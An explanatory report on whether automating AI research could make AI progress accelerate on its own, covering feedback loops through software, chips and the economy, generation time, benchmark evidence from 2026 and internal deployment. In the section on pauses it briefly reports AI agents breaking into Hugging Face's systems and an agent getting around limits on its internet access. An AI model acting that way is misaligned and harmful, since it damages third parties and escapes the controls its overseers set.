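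Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on chips use half of the chips' capacity, better programs can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where laboratories can check results with few resources, such as in making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new architectures, where a proper test takes far more resources.

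A measured r above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that acceleration will last. But a growth spurt could still produce a lot of progress in a short time, and the resulting AI systems might be able to improve the part that was holding them back. In Burtsev's model, a major new architecture can similarly restart acceleration after it has ended. A series of such spurts would be hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration until one ended and no other followed.

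### What laboratories could publish

Most of the uncertainty comes from missing data that laboratories already have or could collect. The table draws mainly on a list of requests by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Data | What the data would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024, including later stages of training | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does |
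| Yearly research spending, adjusted for prices | How fast research effort is growing |
| Division of spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers | How much more AI labour would add to research |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How fast human research labour is growing |
| Trials that give some teams a more capable model | How much research effort one ECI point adds |
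| Results of agents, people and mixed teams at different budgets on real training problems | How soon the easy gains run out |
| Which algorithms AI has improved, and by how much | Whether progress is a growth spurt |

Adjusting for prices matters because computing prices fall quickly while researchers' wages do not. A laboratory that spends twice as much on chips may get far more than twice the computing power. No existing price index fits AI research, so each laboratory would have to build its own.

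Ho and Whitfill would add experiments that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. If most past gains came from better data, they would consider a software-driven explosion less likely, though AI systems might also learn to produce better data.

The division of spending would probably be the easiest to publish, because laboratories already keep accounts and could release percentages without revealing their research methods. The trials would be harder but more valuable, especially if a laboratory repeated them with every new model. A single result would have all the weaknesses of the 9 per cent estimate, but a series would show whether each ECI point added more research effort than the one before.

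## Software alone, chips, or the whole economy

Calculations of whether AI progress could keep accelerating on its own usually hold the supply of chips fixed. But AI can also help people design better chips, manufacture more of them and earn the money to buy them. Progress that would slow down with a fixed supply of chips could keep accelerating if AI helped increase that supply, so the result depends on how much of the economy the calculation includes.

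### Four loops and their delays

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which make AI better at finding more. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the chips, so the same money buys more computation. In the chip production loop, AI helps build factories that make more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop through the economy, in which better AI raises a firm's revenue or a country's output, and some of the extra money pays for computing power and data.

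| Loop | What AI improves | What delays each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods, data | Experiments and training runs |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Testing a new design and putting it into production |
| Chip production | The number of factories and chips | Building factories and supplying them |
| Economic output | Money available for investment | Customers' adoption of AI, then construction |

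A developer can use better software in its own research almost immediately. It usually can't use better hardware until after manufacturing and construction, which Chan and colleagues say take years.

The slower loops may still be more likely to sustain themselves. Forethought puts the chance that a loop is enough by itself, once AI does the research, at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. One plausible reason is that ideas become harder to find, whereas building a second copy of a chip factory needs no new discovery. Forethought bases these figures on qualitative arguments rather than measurements. The figures are also not independent, because the software and chip technology loops would probably both fail if ideas become harder to find faster than Forethought expects. Treating them as independent would wrongly give a chance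 of over 96 per cent that at least one loop is enough.

### When sectors help one another

Two feedback loops that would each die out alone can sustain an acceleration together, like the two laboratories in Burtsev's model. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which this happens. It models a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive.

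A table of elasticities describes the network. This one has two sectors and invented numbers:

| Yearly improvement in | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.7% | +0.5% |
| Chips | +0.3% | +0.6% |

"Yearly improvement" here means the amount added each year, not the percentage growth. If software gets 1 per cent better but the amount added each year rises by only 0.7 per cent, percentage growth falls. Software alone therefore can't sustain an acceleration, and neither can chips alone, whose figure is 0.6. With a single sector, the table has only one number, which Ord calls r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

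For several sectors to accelerate together, the dominant eigenvalue of the table has to be above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which any list of positive numbers eventually grows each time it is multiplied by the table. For these numbers it is about 1.04, so the two sectors together accelerate.

The test is simpler with two sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the product of their effects on each other is greater than the product of their shortfalls from 1. Software falls short by 0.3 and chips by 0.4, which gives a product of 0.12. Their effects on each other are 0.5 and 0.3, which gives a larger product, 0.15, so growth becomes explosive.

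The result is sensitive to small changes. In the next table, only the effect of better software on chips varies. Software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it every year, and chips start at whatever rate lets the two accelerate in step.

| Effect of 1% better software on chips | Dominant eigenvalue | Time until growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2% | 0.97 | Never |
| +0.3% | 1.04 | 27 years |
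| +0.5% | 1.15 | 6 years |

Real chips probably improve too slowly to keep up with software. With the original numbers, software progress slows at first if chips improve less than three-fifths as fast as software, even though the eigenvalue is above 1. A few years of slowing software progress would therefore not rule out a later acceleration through chips.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 per cent automated, growth in the simulation rises towards infinity within six years.

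Such limited automation elsewhere could matter if software almost sustains itself. Suppose software's own figure in the first table were 0.95 instead of 0.7. The product of the shortfalls would then be only 0.02. If better chips helped software as much as before, an effect of software on chips of 0.05 would be enough to pass the threshold. But a system that passed it so narrowly would accelerate far too slowly to reach infinity in six years, so the simulation presumably has much stronger feedback or a large jump in research effort at the start.

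The six years assume that AI already does all software research, which was not yet true of Anthropic in August 2026, so they are not a forecast. The infinite growth at the end shouldn't be taken literally either. The useful result is the steep acceleration within a few years.

In the model, the result holds despite human bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. This resembles Tadepalli's condition that the human share of research must shrink quickly. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and his co-author Anton Korinek, acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research. The simulation shows only that modest automation outside software could be enough.

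### When revenue buys more chips

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a case in which money buys computing power and data. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1:

- the software loop, which is the product of the return to research, the capability response and the research response
- a training loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for larger training runs and more data
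- a research loop, in which the money pays for more experiments and more AI researchers

In the training loop, a developer gets better models by spending its growing revenue on larger training runs. This doesn't involve any discoveries, and the developer's algorithms could stay the same.

Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the whole condition, but their figures allow a rough attempt. The software loop has a strength of about 0.6, since each ECI point added about 9 per cent to research effort and 15 per cent was needed. The other two loops have to supply the remaining 0.4. If computing makes up two-thirds of research spending, and computing purchases rise in proportion to output, the requirement is

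output gain per ECI point × 6.5 × (1 + 2/3) > 0.4

The 6.5 measures how much capability responds, here to training compute, so output has to rise by about 4 per cent for each ECI point. If staff gains add only 3 per cent to research effort per point, as they might once computing's share is taken into account, output has to rise by about 7 per cent per point.

The effect on whole economies has been far smaller. At 4 per cent a point, the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 would have raised output by more than 80 per cent. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

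The answer is different for AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year (an assumed figure), their revenue grows by between 7 and 8 per cent per point, which exceeds the lower requirement and is about equal to the higher one. An AI company could therefore be in a self-sustaining loop even if the wider economy is not.

This calculation is probably too favourable to the company, because it attributes all the revenue growth to better models. Some of that growth must have come from customers who were slow to adopt earlier models. The calculation also assumes that the company can buy as many chips as it can afford at today's prices. One company may be able to do so, but if every developer tries, chip prices will rise until production catches up with demand.

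### The case for broad automation

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that the widest loop, which runs through the whole economy, matters most. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this to research and development, split evenly between private and public. Investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half of the growth, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

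They also note that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They estimate that one per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times the effect of one per cent more research. They conclude that if AI can do most jobs, firms will gain more by using it throughout the economy than by using it for research. The larger economy could then reinvest its output and might grow at least ten times as fast as today, with formal research playing only a minor part.

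They have doubts about the software loop because AI research needs compute for experiments. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the same value held between researchers and experiments in AI, they argue, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the equal-weight formula for research effort, that value limits the gain from unlimited research labour to a factor of about five. Developers would then need more chips, and AI could speed up the supply only if many firms in the chip industry used it.

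Erdil and Barnett also expect researchers to be among the last workers whom AI replaces. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks medical scientists do required only abstract reasoning. The rest needed laboratory skills, equipment or work with other people. By the time AI could do all 14 tasks, it would already have taken over many routine jobs.

In a review of economic models of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly increase economic growth even without automated research, because machines could make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

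But the most valuable use of AI may not be the first to speed up AI progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single developer could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A few million extra workers would be a small addition to the American labour force of well over 100 million people, but they would outnumber the few thousand researchers at a leading AI company by about a thousand to one. AI could therefore transform AI research long before there is enough computing power for it to do most people's jobs.

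The historical figures are also limited because they measure what research contributed when the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year. They provide little evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology used only to automate research would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which is done almost entirely on computers and often has clear measures of success. For these reasons, and because AI developers have unmatched data on their own workflows, Chan and colleagues expect them to automate AI research before most other work. Events since Erdil and Barnett wrote in early 2025 favour this order. By August 2026, Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its research, while most executives elsewhere still saw no effect on productivity or jobs. This doesn't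 settle which loop will matter more in the long run, because progress will still have to wait for the wider loops if computing power limits the software loop.

Epoch AI's *GATE* model lets users explore the widest loop under their own assumptions. The first part of the model turns investment into computing power and better algorithms, the second turns those into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into economic output, some of which goes back into AI. Faster expansion costs more in the model. For example, doubling the number of chip factories in one year would cost more than doubling it over four years. The model also includes limits on energy and on the heat that large amounts of computation release.

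*GATE* is less useful for comparing broad automation with research automation. It leaves out productivity growth from research unrelated to AI, so it can't show what automating research in medicine or materials science would add. It also assumes that a single planner, rather than competing companies, sets investment to benefit consumers, so it can't show how many firms would take part. In the basic version the planner knows the future, so uncertainty about whether AI will pay off never discourages investment. Users can add such uncertainty, which should slow the loop.

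### Chips, power and money in 2026

The wider loops start from growth that is already very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year. For the chip loops to accelerate anything, AI would have to push growth above this rate. The computing power used to train notable models has grown even faster, 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. If a training run now took 5 per cent of the world's capacity (an invented figure) and both trends continued, in about ten years a run of the same length would need all of it.

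Chips also need data centres with enough electricity. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Developers may have moved some of these projects elsewhere, in which case not all of that capacity was lost. But better algorithms can't remove local opposition, and faster AI progress could increase it.

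Money is the third limit. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Most of this investment is funded by investors rather than revenue, so the economic loop currently depends on what investors expect AI to earn. One disappointing model could shrink a developer's budget even while the developer's sales were growing. AI companies also probably collect only a small part of the value their products create, and they can't spend the rest on chips.

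Investors can't keep increasing their spending at the current pace for long unless the economy grows much faster too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI spending starts at 1 per cent of world output and its share triples every year. After four years it would reach 81 per cent and could not triple again. Because chip prices fall, computing power could keep growing after spending levelled off, but more slowly than before. So an AI company whose loop looks self-sustaining today would eventually need the economy-wide loop to become strong too. That would require AI to raise output far more than the executives in the survey expect.

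### Which boundary fits Drexler's account

Drexler's technology base extends beyond any one laboratory and includes chip design. A calculation for a single firm treats its competitors' discoveries and its suppliers' better chips as outside inputs, but in Drexler's account the same process produces them. The boundary that best fits his account therefore includes software and chip technology across the whole industry. His premise that AI will speed up every human task would eventually extend the boundary to factories and power stations too.

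The network model shows why Drexler's picture is compatible with very different speeds of progress. Software could advance faster than chips for a while and then be held back by a lack of them, or the two could advance together at a pace closer to that of the chip industry.

| Boundary | Likely speed | What outsiders could see | Firms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fastest, if experiments allow | Little before a model's release | Possibly one |
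| Software and chip technology | Slower | New chips and orders to manufacturers | A few developers, chip designers and manufacturers |
| Chip production added | Slower still | New factories, data centres and power stations | A long chain of suppliers |
| Whole economy | Slowest to start | Job losses, then rapid economic growth | Thousands |

A software-driven acceleration could be harder to detect than a broad one. Chan and colleagues warn that developers could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, because they use their newest systems internally first. Erdil and Barnett instead expect a "diffuse and salient" takeoff, with waves of job losses well before growth becomes explosive. An observer would therefore need to watch both the leading laboratories and employment to avoid missing a software-driven acceleration or underestimating a broad one.

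However, a software acceleration might not stay hidden for long. A developer that ran short of computing power for experiments would have to order more chips and find somewhere to run them, and its suppliers would see demand jump.

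## How quickly the loop turns, and whether growth stays smooth

The equations for self-sustaining acceleration treat progress as continuous, so in the equations each gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. A real laboratory has to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the improvement helps with further research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that generation time determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, and that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

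### Turns that shrink towards zero

Ord describes progress as a series of turns, each of which takes some time and raises capability by some amount. He proves that growth in this model reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the turns, however many there are, add up to a finite time.
- With enough turns, capability passes every finite level.

The first condition is hard to meet because the turns must shorten quickly. If they last 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, and only a finite number of turns fit before any given date. If they last 1 year, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, all of them fit into two years. The second condition is much easier to meet. It holds if every turn adds the same amount, or even if the gains shrink as slowly as 1, a half, a third, a quarter and so on.

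Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every turn takes six months, and that the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by 8, and so on. After five years capability has risen by a factor of about 36 quadrillion and is doubling every 18 days, but it never becomes infinite. An r above 1 is enough for infinite growth in Jones's equation, but in Ord's model the turns must also shrink towards zero.

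### A floor of three months

Ord uses a model that AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 to show how each turn of the loop could take less time than the last. In the model, computing speed doubles every two years until AI researchers that run on the same computers take over the work of improving them. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed in the model becomes infinite four years after the AI researchers take over.

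Now suppose that no turn can take less than three months. The table compares the two cases with one in which AI never speeds up the work.

| Years since the start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor | Speed if every doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 4 |
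| 6 | – | 8,192 | 8 |

With the floor on how short a turn can get, growth eventually becomes exponential, multiplying speed by 16 every year, compared with 1.4 before AI took over. The two accelerating cases are identical until three months before the singularity. Until then, nobody could tell them apart from past progress, but someone who knew the shortest possible turn would know which one to expect.

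Ord thinks some floor is very likely. Once the loop reaches it, growth becomes exponential, as in the table, if each turn raises capability by the same proportion, and linear if each turn adds the same amount.

Burtsev derives a similar limit in a different way. In his model, a laboratory with more researchers and chips does more research, but feedback can multiply an extra gain in capability at most once per turn of the loop. If feedback multiplies the gain by 1.1 each turn and a turn takes six months (invented numbers), the gain grows by at most 21 per cent a year. If a turn takes one month, the gain could more than triple in a year.

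### Four phases, and what rising growth rates show

Ord sketches how an explosion might go if each turn of the loop takes some minimum time. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the turns get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the turns are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at the faster pace of machine research. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could come from chips, training data or the design of neural networks, so it might be far below the limits of intelligence.

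The growth rate rises only in the second of these phases, and that phase ends. Ord gives the example of a system whose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If this pattern continued for a year, capability would rise about 310-fold, but it would still be finite at any later date, however long the pattern lasted. Rising growth rates are therefore not evidence that a singularity is coming. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether one is coming, because faster growth can follow slow growth. He suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

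Growth can be dangerous without being singular, or even continuing to accelerate. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Burtsev's simulations show that smooth growth can also leave very little time to react. He sets two arbitrary thresholds, one for roughly human-level AI and one for AI far beyond it, and assumes that an improvement takes half a year to start helping with research. Getting from the first threshold to the second takes 72 years without feedback, but only 0.45 years in his fastest simulation, where feedback is very strong. That is shorter than the half-year turn of the loop, so nothing that AI achieves after the first threshold can help research before the second. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show that people might have to react to an acceleration before they had seen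 one full turn of the loop at human level.

### How long real turns take

| What AI improves | Length of a turn | What keeps it from being shorter |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions | Seconds | Trying out the new version |
| The main training run | Months | Experiments, then the run itself |
| The supply of chips | Years | Building and equipping factories |
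| A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the finest chips | Decades | Research, then a whole industry to build the machines |

The shortest loops probably run out of improvements soonest. An agent could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times in a day, but the underlying model would stay the same, and Ord thinks this is very unlikely to lead to runaway progress. The pace over several years therefore depends mostly on loops that take months.

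Better algorithms don't necessarily shorten those loops, because competition encourages laboratories to use the compute they save to train a better model rather than to finish training sooner. If they keep doing so, the time between model generations will hardly fall, and acceleration will have to come from larger gains in each generation.

Human bottlenecks also add time. AI might find a way around them, but technologik argues in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that this can take years too. The essay's example is the Indian drug industry, which avoided the costs of Western research by inventing much cheaper ways to make medicines, but needed years of testing and dealings with regulators to do it. Research inside an AI laboratory involves fewer regulators, so the comparison is more convincing for the wider economy than for research on algorithms.

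### Many services or one shared model

Drexler's account suggests that progress may be smooth because many separate services would improve at different times. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with ten AI services each handling one week of work in sequence. When one service becomes twice as fast, the project gets half a week shorter. If all ten services double in speed on different dates during a year, the project shrinks to five weeks in small steps. But if they all run on the same base model, a new version that doubles their speed would cut the project to five weeks on the day of the upgrade.

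Upgrading services at different times doesn't always make overall progress smooth either. If the ten services ran in parallel and the project had to wait for the slowest, the pace would stay the same until the tenth upgrade, when it would double. Staggered upgrades smooth overall progress only if faster services can compensate for slower ones or if the project's total time is the sum of the services' times.

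AI research today is closer to the shared-model case, because laboratories use a few general models for most of the work. But a new model doesn't improve every task equally. In a November 2026 update on its research, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 per cent in launching them, and 25 per cent in writing code to run models for users. An upgrade has much less room to raise the first figure than the last. A new shared model could therefore cause a jump in some tasks while barely changing others, which would make the overall jump smaller than in the example.

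Outsiders also see progress in steps partly because developers choose when to release it. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. With the company's unreleased models included, the pattern looks like a steady acceleration.

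Total growth can also accelerate when each service grows at a steady rate, if some grow faster than others. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold a year throughout and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share rose. On a logarithmic chart, the same figures looked close to a straight line. An industry's research output could accelerate in the same way while its most automated tasks or firms grew to dominate it, and the acceleration would stop once they had.

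### How the scale can bend a straight line

Whether progress looks smooth or accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo is logarithmic, so a program that gained a hypothetical 100 points every year would multiply its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year. Ord points out that one could describe the same history as linear or exponential.

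A time horizon can bend even more sharply. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. Suppose an AI system's failures become rarer by the same amount each year:

| Year | Failures per 100 hours | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | No limit |

The values in the middle column change linearly, while those in the last column go to infinity. The system has become perfectly reliable at one kind of task, which is useful but is not an intelligence explosion. Likewise, an infinite time horizon would mean that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it would not show that the system could do anything else.

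Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a real distortion of this sort. He used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons doubled at the same pace before and after they reached 30 minutes, AI systems must have improved faster afterward.

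Some features of growth remain when the scale changes. Ord shows that if a quantity reaches infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does too. A jump also remains a jump on any scale that rises continuously with the original, although it may look larger or smaller.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, the group that reproduced Christiano's test, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It found ten events that each brought more progress, on at least one measure, than a century at the earlier rate would have. They include the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that was far larger than any earlier ship.

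Large jumps are possible, but we can't estimate how common they are from these ten cases, because the researchers specifically looked for jumps. A jump on one measure also may not matter much, as the *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure. Its builders got the jump by spending far more on a single ship than anyone had before. An AI developer could similarly get a jump in capability by training an unusually large model, without any change in the pace of research.

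### Capability scores since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best evidence on AI as a whole. Epoch AI found that the top score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, without a sudden jump in the score itself. Since then it has climbed by about 14 or 15 points a year, and the pace had not clearly increased again by September 2026.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have accelerated again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, including results for unreleased models, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its main figures. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power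 was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI progress and not just coding. It also fits Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone contributes a factor of about 1.7, which is less than two.

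The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The 1.4 figure may partly explain why Epoch AI's index looked steady, since the index follows the best model from any developer. METR also acknowledged that the tests mostly use easy-to-check tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the reasoning.

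Even if the factor of 1.9 were certain, we could not tell from it which of Ord's phases had begun. It could be the start of a long climb in the growth rate, or a one-time gain from better tools. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next year, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

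### Time horizons and real work

METR's time horizons show a similar bend. They used to double about every seven months, or roughly triple each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and they could not sustain that growth once reinforcement learning took up a large part of their budgets. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly suggests that this increase may have moved the old trend forward by less than a year without permanently changing its slope.

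The measurements are too rough to settle such questions. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two more successes could lift a model's horizon considerably. METR (2026) also notes that the curve it fits to the results has too few adjustable parameters, so a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower horizon at 80 per cent success.

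By spring 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models. The longest task took people about 16 hours, and METR said its suite could not measure time horizons beyond that. The horizon estimates for those models therefore can't show whether growth sped up, slowed down or jumped.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that exponential growth had continued on tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. So the predicted slowdown had not clearly arrived by late 2026, but the smooth curve covers only tasks with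 checkable answers, which are just part of research.

Records of real work point to shorter horizons. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents' 50 per cent horizon on this work was only a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

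Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures show rapid growth. In October the agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March at tasks half as long, so their time horizon at the March success rate had more than doubled in seven months. METR's recent trend of doubling every four months would have produced about a 3.4-fold rise, and these figures are too coarse to rule that out. As the agents improved, researchers may also have given them harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress.

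The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that AI systems' performance on its tests of cyberattack skills had risen above the previous trend. Programs can usually check whether an attack has worked, so this result again fits a pattern of fast progress where feedback is clear.

### Pauses by decision

Some of the delays in 2026 were deliberate. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

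A pause lengthens the generation time and, like a week's wait for approval, delays more progress when research is fast. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a two-week pause would delay as much progress as a 20-week pause does now. Developers would then have a stronger commercial reason to avoid pausing, just when they had the least time to understand their systems.

Pauses can also make progress less smooth. Researchers can keep designing improvements while training is stopped, so the next model may include more of them than usual and be a larger step forward. The pauses of 2026 did not stop progress for long. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

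Zvi also reports that OpenAI published its models' improvement in perplexity and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing the industry. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A limit on yearly progress would depend on the choice of scale, as any chart does. A limit of one point a year would allow a 10 per cent improvement from a score of 10, but 20 per cent from a score of 5.

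## Research systems kept inside a firm or sold to everyone

An AI developer with a better automated researcher can keep it for its own projects or sell its services to anyone, including rivals and chip designers. Keeping it speeds up only that developer's research, while selling it spreads the speed-up through the industry, which is closer to what Drexler described. Most developers do both, giving a new system to their own staff first and to customers later, sometimes without all its functions.

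In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use a growing number of their best systems this way, possibly without ever releasing them.

### What a developer gains by selling or keeping

A developer can't use the chips that serve its customers for its own research, but giving up that capacity may set its research back less than it seems. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, rents out 8,000 of them and keeps 2,000 (these numbers are invented). If λ, the elasticity of research output with respect to the number of researchers, is 0.4, keeping all 10,000 would produce only about 1.9 times as much research as keeping 2,000. At λ = 0.7, it would produce about 3.1 times as much. If a year's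 rent pays for enough chips to run another 10,000, the developer can use 10,000 for its own research the following year and rent out the other 10,000. A developer that sold nothing would need investors to pay for the same expansion.

This argument for selling gets weaker as research speeds up, because the developer then loses more progress in a year with fewer AI researchers. Selling also helps the developer less if chips are so scarce that it can't buy more with the revenue.

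Customers provide information as well as money. They try a system on tasks the developer's staff would not have thought of, and they complain when it fails. Stix and colleagues point out that a developer has less reason to make a system safe and reliable if only its own staff use it, and may discover the system's faults only after something goes wrong.

The main commercial reason to keep a research system in-house is to stop competitors from using it. Stix and colleagues argue that if the first company to reach human-level AI would win most of the market, developers might hold back their best systems and say less about them until they had a decisive product. But holding a system back works only if competitors can't get something nearly as good elsewhere. A developer with a two-month lead could lose its customers to a rival that sells its system to everyone, and its research advantage might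 not last long enough to make up for the lost revenue.

Developers can also sell a system but restrict how customers use it. Several leading developers' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's output to build competing models. Such terms are hard to enforce, because a developer can't easily tell whether a rival's engineer is debugging a training program or an ordinary website. They also don't stop a chip designer from using the model to design better chips, which every AI developer can then buy.

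Even a customer who gets a new model on the day its training ends has a weaker research system than the developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a company can let a model read its private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems internally, which it would not allow a customer to do. The company's researchers often use versions that comply with any request, and they can keep training a model on the company's own code without waiting for the next release.

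### Restricted releases in 2026

Developers said they imposed their most prominent restrictions on access in 2026 because of the risk of cyberattacks rather than competition. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It therefore released the model only to a small number of partners, around 50 organisations according to Dataconomy (2026), mainly for cyber defence. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, and the company had never before published a system card for a model it did not make generally available.

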